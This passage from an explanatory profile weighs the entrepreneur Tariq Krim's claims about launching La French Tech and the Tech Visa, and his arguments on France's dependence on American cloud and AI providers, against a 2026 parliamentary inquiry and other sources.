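Krim's official biography says that his "2013 government mission" was "key to the launch of La French Tech, the Tech Visa". The 2014 report can't have launched La French Tech, because it lists "French tech" among the government's existing measures for start-ups. Krim thought it was too early to judge those measures and asked whether others were needed.

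The idea also predated the report. In October 2012 Pellerin proposed a digital district in and around eastern Paris, partly in response to London's Tech City, according to Opinions Libres. By the end of the year this had become a national plan for "Quartiers numériques", or digital districts. The Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, studied how to set them up and reported in July 2013. The government introduced the name La French Tech at the end of 2013 and began awarding the label to cities in November 2014.

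The mission itself could have had some influence before Krim finished writing. The Conseil national du numérique says that Pellerin assigned it to him when the preparatory work on the digital districts began. In his acknowledgements, Krim thanks Philippe Dewost, who worked on the plans at the Caisse des Dépôts. So he was in contact with people who designed the programme, and his stories about French engineers suited its promotion abroad. The website Bonjour La French Tech later published an English summary (Krim, *France a nation of visionary technologists*), which left out Quaero and the criticism of procurement.

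But La French Tech did not follow Krim's priorities. In 2014 it was allocated €215 million over five years, of which €200 million was for investment in start-up accelerators and €15 million for international promotion. Neither sum addressed his complaints about public purchasing or the state's own software. The phrase "key to the launch" is therefore too strong without evidence from Pellerin or the people who ran the programme. Krim later criticised the French Tech model.

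His claim about the visa is somewhat better supported. In the report, Krim acknowledged that Hollande had already announced a visa for foreign entrepreneurs, and he proposed extending the idea to engineers and developers. The French Tech Visa, which arrived in 2017, covered entrepreneurs, employees and investors, according to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale. The part for employees resembles his proposal, but other people also wanted to attract foreign engineers, and the visa came three years after the report.

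Discussion of digital sovereignty had begun before Krim's mission, although the biography also says the mission "sparked an early conversation" on the subject. In July 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the American surveillance programme PRISM, members of the CNNum asked for more work on surveillance and digital sovereignty. Krim's report puts the word "sovereign" in quotation marks and uses it for the kind of state project that he thought large groups handled badly.

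Several of the other proposals came about in some form. Programming entered the primary school curriculum in 2016, though the CNNum had already called for computing lessons in June 2013. The state opened a catalogue of public source code in 2021, which does part of what Krim's proposed French GitHub was meant to do. In 2014 it appointed Henri Verdier as its first chief data officer, and a year later it put him in charge of the directorate that coordinates ministries' information systems. This made him fairly close to a state CTO, but without the task of promoting French technology across the economy. It is unclear whether any public fund adopted the 20% rule.

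## What does Krim argue about dependence on American technology, and how well does it stand up?

After leaving the council, Krim kept arguing from outside government. His main complaint is that France depends on a few American companies for essential digital services, and that French decisions caused much of this dependence.

His main outlet is Cybernetica, which he calls a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, though it is sometimes described as a think tank. In his official biography, he calls another venture, The Sovereign Way, a "private think tank". Elsewhere he calls it a "strategic advisory firm", which is probably more accurate, since its stated purpose is to help leaders and organisations deal with digital uncertainty.

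Krim gives no founding date for either. His *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée* (2023) cites articles on Cybernetica's site, so the site existed by September 2023. The newsletter published 16 posts between 18 May and 31 August 2026, about one a week. The last was Cybernetica's *L'antichambre de la singularité* (2026). Krim describes the newsletter as the leading French one on its subject but gives no subscriber numbers.

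Krim therefore sells advice on the problem he writes about, and his warnings could bring him clients. He also founded Human Intention, a new "product-oriented AI lab", and co-founded The Media Company, a new film studio that uses generative AI. He names no products from the lab or films from the studio.

### France on someone else's computer

On 17 May 2021 the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, presented a new policy on cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power on a provider's machines. French companies would license Google's and Microsoft's cloud software, install it in France and sell the service to public bodies. In *Lettre à ceux qui veulent faire tourner la France*, Krim (2021) protested that this put American companies at the heart of the state. He addressed the essay to people who wanted to run France "on someone else's computer", a phrase he had seen on a sticker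 at a security conference in the 1990s.

His main example was the Health Data Hub, a state platform that makes French medical data available for research, which the government had put on Microsoft's cloud. Krim pointed out that two American laws, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the Cloud Act, can require American companies to hand over data from their European servers without telling the person concerned. The government had replied that no French provider could host the platform, and that Privacy Shield, an agreement between the EU and the United States, protected the data. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement in July 2020. The government then gave itself two years to find another host.

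Krim was right to worry about this case. In the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), deputies judged the choice of Microsoft a failure on every count, from data protection to performance, and reported that the platform had finally left Microsoft.

Krim also objected to the cost of leaving American cloud providers. He said they gave start-ups free credits, sometimes worth several hundred thousand euros, and that the bills rose sharply once the start-ups had raised money. For a large project, moving elsewhere could cost millions. He asked Microsoft's director of legal affairs whether the state had negotiated a cheap way out and access to the source code, but the director couldn't answer. Five years later, the deputies were still asking the government for the decree that would regulate cloud credits.

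Krim conceded that the American services were easy to use and quick to set up, and he had used Amazon's himself. Customers of French providers often had to combine products from several companies to get the same result. But he saw no major difference in the functions most projects need. He wanted the state to bring French providers together, hire the best developers at competitive salaries, and rely much more on free software, whose code anyone may inspect and change.

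Krim was less convincing when he argued that the cloud is essentially software and needs few resources beyond talent. A cloud provider also has to pay for buildings, servers and electricity. Philippe Latombe, the deputy who chaired the 2026 inquiry, put the cost of one large data centre at tens of billions of dollars, which he thought France could not raise without foreign capital. That figure fits the biggest AI projects, though, and hosting tax records or school websites costs far less.

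Krim had a stake in this dispute, because at the end of the essay he announced a platform, supported by several French cloud companies, that would give citizens control of their own data. His current biographies don't mention the platform.

### How France lost its lead

In his September 2023 article for the journal Annales des Mines, Krim explained how he thought the dependence arose. Before the internet, he wrote, France could build telephone, satellite and mobile networks almost entirely with its own manufacturers. He admitted that this was a closed world, in which manufacturers, standards bodies and operators planned innovation in advance.

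The telecoms and consumer electronics industry declined first. Companies such as Thomson and Alcatel disappeared or broke up. Krim thinks politicians saw them as ordinary manufacturers and overlooked their essential patents on formats such as MP3, which he had defended in the music disputes of the early 2000s. Privatisation and competition pitted France Télécom's research laboratories against Silicon Valley. After 2007, the iPhone ended Europe's lead in mobile phones.

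Meanwhile, the state and large companies handed their software work to consultancies and IT service companies. They lost the programmers who could build custom systems, and bought ready-made products instead. American start-ups were also hiring some of the best French engineers. Krim criticised the reliance on contractors in 2014, and the 2026 inquiry supports him on this point. It found that the loss of skills helped lock ministries into non-European products.

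Krim argues that France copied the American model of the unicorn, a private company worth at least a billion dollars, without understanding how much these companies' growth depended on rented platforms. A start-up pays for search engine visibility, social network promotion and cloud servers, and it reaches customers through app stores. Much of the money it raises therefore goes to American companies.

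Krim's figures are from October 2022, when the world had 1,191 unicorns worth a total of $3,853 billion. France had 24 of them, accounting for 1.52% of the total value.

| Country | Unicorns | Combined value | Share of world value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 644 | $2,074 billion | 53.8% |
| China | 172 | $669 billion | 17.4% |
| United Kingdom | 46 | $208 billion | 5.4% |
| India | 70 | $203 billion | 5.3% |
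| Germany | 29 | $81 billion | 2.1% |
| France | 24 | $58 billion | 1.52% |

French unicorns were few and fairly small, worth $2.4 billion each on average, compared with $3.2 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. But this doesn't show that rented platforms held them back. British start-ups depended on the same American platforms, and their combined value was more than three times that of the French ones. American start-ups paid for these platforms too, and Krim's own examples of companies that grew by using them include Uber, Airbnb and Dropbox. A bigger home market and more venture capital, which he had mentioned in 2014, explain the American lead at least as well.

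In his 2014 report, Krim was more hopeful about start-ups and did not treat foreign ownership of the cloud as a problem. By 2023, unicorns had become a national goal under President Emmanuel Macron, and many of France's largest companies had moved important systems to American clouds. The war in Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China also persuaded him that France had chosen a strategy for peacetime.

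His view of start-ups changed less than his tone. In 2023 he still praised American investors for supporting talented founders through years of losses and criticised French ones for wanting quick profits, but he had turned against growth that a company buys from a platform. He also blames La French Tech, a programme that he elsewhere says began with his own report for Pellerin.

Krim ends the article by saying that France can either build infrastructure independent of the large American platforms or negotiate a security pact with them, though nobody has yet worked out what it would have to give up economically and politically for such a pact. Either way, he argues, France needs digital resilience, the ability to keep a minimum service running if a conflict brings sabotaged submarine cables, cyberattacks and jammed communications.

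Krim's main example is Ukraine, which he says moved the core of its digital state to Amazon and Microsoft before the conflict. He concludes that the cloud has become a tool of geopolitical bargaining. But Ukraine's choice also suggests that a country's data can be safer in a foreign cloud during an invasion. Krim doesn't specify which services France would need to keep running, or what that would cost.

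### From the cloud to AI

According to InCyber (2025), Krim told the opening session of that year's InCyber Forum, a cybersecurity conference in Lille, that the web and the operating system Linux were born in Europe and that one phone in three was once European. He said Europe has a large market but "doesn't know how to scale products".

Most of Cybernetica's posts in the summer of 2026 were about AI, and several discussed Washington's power to decide who may use the best American models. A post of 15 June, whose title translates as "Embargo on intelligence", describes a world in which a person's passport determines their productivity. Two weeks later the newsletter argued that Washington's ban on two models, Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6, had forced customers to look at the price of what they were buying. In July it argued that the Chinese model Kimi K3 made it necessary to rethink everything,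 and that Europe wasn't ready.

Cybernetica also suggested that France could learn from China's AI companies and asked whether the AI boom was a bubble. For the 2027 presidential election, it proposed a minimal strategy of sovereignty, cybersecurity and "cognitive autonomy". After hackers broke into systems at the tax authority and the education ministry, it called for a national cyberdefence plan. The headlines and summaries have no byline and several are questions, so they are better evidence of the topics Krim's newsletter covers than of what he thinks France should do about AI.

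The American restrictions made one of his older warnings look more realistic. In 2021 Krim wrote that an American president could, with a simple order, ban the use of American platforms in Europe under the export law that Donald Trump had used against the Chinese company Huawei. In July 2026 Latombe told the inquiry that American pressure had led to the blocking of Anthropic's latest AI models. A "kill switch", or remote cut-off, was therefore no longer just a hypothesis.

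The deputies also examined the case of Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services and means of payment because of sanctions. Krim's main fear, a general cut-off of cloud services, was still hypothetical, and the deputies wanted economists to estimate the damage it would do.

### Is licensed American software safe enough?

SecNumCloud is the French state's security qualification for cloud providers. Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs in 2021, argued that a French company could obtain it while running American software under licence, and that this would remove the risk of American interference. The idea is that American authorities can give orders to Microsoft but have much less power over a French company that runs the machines and keeps the data.

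Krim compared this to a fast-food franchise. He said the United States could still ban the export of the software, and that the code could contain a hidden backdoor. Ministers had pointed out that France's nuclear programme also relied on American technology. Krim answered that France had been given the plans for that technology but would probably not get the source code of the cloud software.

His reply is more convincing about the risk of a cut-off than about spying. A French operator offers some protection against American demands for data, which were the problem with the Health Data Hub. Krim presents no evidence of a backdoor, and French software can have security flaws too. But a licence doesn't help much if the American supplier has to stop sending updates, a vulnerability the deputies also identified. They urged companies to move sensitive data to SecNumCloud services immediately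 and stop using American providers, so they too saw a risk in American ownership.

### Can France afford to do without it?

Most organisations consider total digital sovereignty unrealistic, and companies prefer resilience to complete independence, according to Capgemini's *La majorité des organisations estiment qu’une souveraineté numérique totale est un objectif* (2026). Capgemini, a large French IT services company, has a stake in that conclusion because it is a partner with Orange in Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud under the kind of arrangement Krim attacked in 2021.

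Others have reached a similar view. Atlantico's *Et si nous avions tout faux en nous focalisant sur notre souveraineté* (2026) appeared after the Dutch government vetoed an American group's purchase of the IT company Solvinity. It focuses on how to keep dependence from becoming a strategic vulnerability rather than on whether to be sovereign.

This objection applies to a demand for complete autonomy, which Krim doesn't quite make. He accepts that France also depends on technology from Taiwan, South Korea and China. According to one of the Cybernetica articles he cited in 2023, digital sovereignty is dead and resilience has succeeded it. In 2021 he opposed moving every public service to the cloud and wanted to keep telephone and face-to-face services alongside the web.

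Partial independence may be affordable, at least in software. The deputies estimated that French administrations spend €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers, and that existing alternatives could replace €1 billion of it. They cited the gendarmerie, an early adopter of open-source software, as a model for other services. But administrations that switch also have to pay for migration and training, and replacing office software doesn't reduce France's dependence on foreign chips.

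### Regulation, capital and customers

Patrick Pouyanné, the chief executive of TotalEnergies, offered a different explanation at the 2025 InCyber Forum. He thought excessive regulation, on top of a lack of capital, drove European start-ups to the United States. He wanted a single European financial market and one regulator for all 27 member states. He also said he was uncomfortable having to choose between Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and he kept TotalEnergies' most sensitive geological data out of American clouds. According to InCyber, François-Noël Buffet, a junior interior minister, agreed that European and national rules were stifling innovation.

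Krim does not fully answer this. In 2021 he wanted regulators to do more to counterbalance the large platforms, but he also warned that the new certification would be hard to obtain and could discourage small French companies. So he recognised that rules can protect the companies big enough to comply with them. He largely agrees with Pouyanné about capital, although he puts more blame on investors for being impatient and failing to understand products.

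The 2026 inquiry attributed the financing of American technology companies to public contracts, a unified market and venture capital. Capital is therefore only part of the explanation, and Krim's old complaint that small companies struggle to win public contracts still applies. The deputies disagreed with Pouyanné and Buffet about regulation, and regarded the EU's plan to simplify its digital rules as a gift to large technology companies.

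### Where the debate stood in 2026, and how prominent Krim was

The inquiry held 45 hearings with 112 people before adopting its report on 8 July 2026. Its findings only partly support the alarm in Krim's 2021 essay. Ministries still hosted most of their systems themselves, and when they paid for commercial hosting, they mostly used European providers. They depended most on Microsoft's operating systems and office software, Oracle's databases, and VMware's tools for running many virtual computers on one machine. State-owned companies, however, systematically used non-European clouds.

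Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy who wrote the report, proposed making open-source software compulsory in public contracts by 2030, giving preference to European suppliers, and creating a full digital ministry with an authority that could veto large state projects. The last idea resembles the state chief technology officer Krim had long wanted, but with clearer powers. Latombe supported the ministry and the European preference but opposed her proposed moratorium on data centres that fail a sovereignty test, because he thought France needed the foreign investment.

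Krim would agree with much of this, but that isn't evidence that he influenced it. Latombe had written his own report on digital sovereignty in 2021, and many companies and associations campaign for the same measures. Krim isn't on the inquiry's list of people heard, and its recommendations and proposals don't mention him, though the report is more than 450 pages long and could cite him elsewhere.

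His absence is notable because the deputies heard others who work on the same subject, including Bernard Benhamou of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, the entrepreneur Yann Lechelle and Cédric O. They also heard Maya Noël, who runs the association France Digitale, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that people in the field take Krim seriously. Annales des Mines published his article, and the InCyber Forum put him in its opening session alongside ministers and former ambassadors. But the InCyber account comes from the conference's own organisation, and there is little evidence that the wider press draws on his views on sovereignty. Even the tributes that Krim quotes on his own site, from The Economist and Le Point, praise him as an entrepreneur. He appears to be an established commentator on digital sovereignty, but this evidence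 doesn't support his official biography's claim that he is "one of the leading voices" in Europe.
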